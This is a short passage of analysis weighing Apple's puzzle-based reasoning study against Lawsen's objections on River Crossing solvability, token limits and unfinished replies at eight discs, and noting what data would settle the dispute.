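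The River Crossing objection succeeded completely, and Apple withdrew the puzzles. The token-limit objection failed on Lawsen's own corrected figures. His claim that models choose to stop is true of at least one reply, but he offers no evidence that this was common at eight discs, where the full solution would fit on a few pages.

The lack of a count of unfinished replies weakens both sides' arguments. If accuracy at eight discs were zero, the not-wrong rate could still be anywhere from 100 per cent, if every failure was a correct list that stopped early, to zero, if every failure contained an illegal move. Apple's data on first mistakes make illegal moves the likelier explanation for most failures, but counting the failures of each kind would require the replies themselves.
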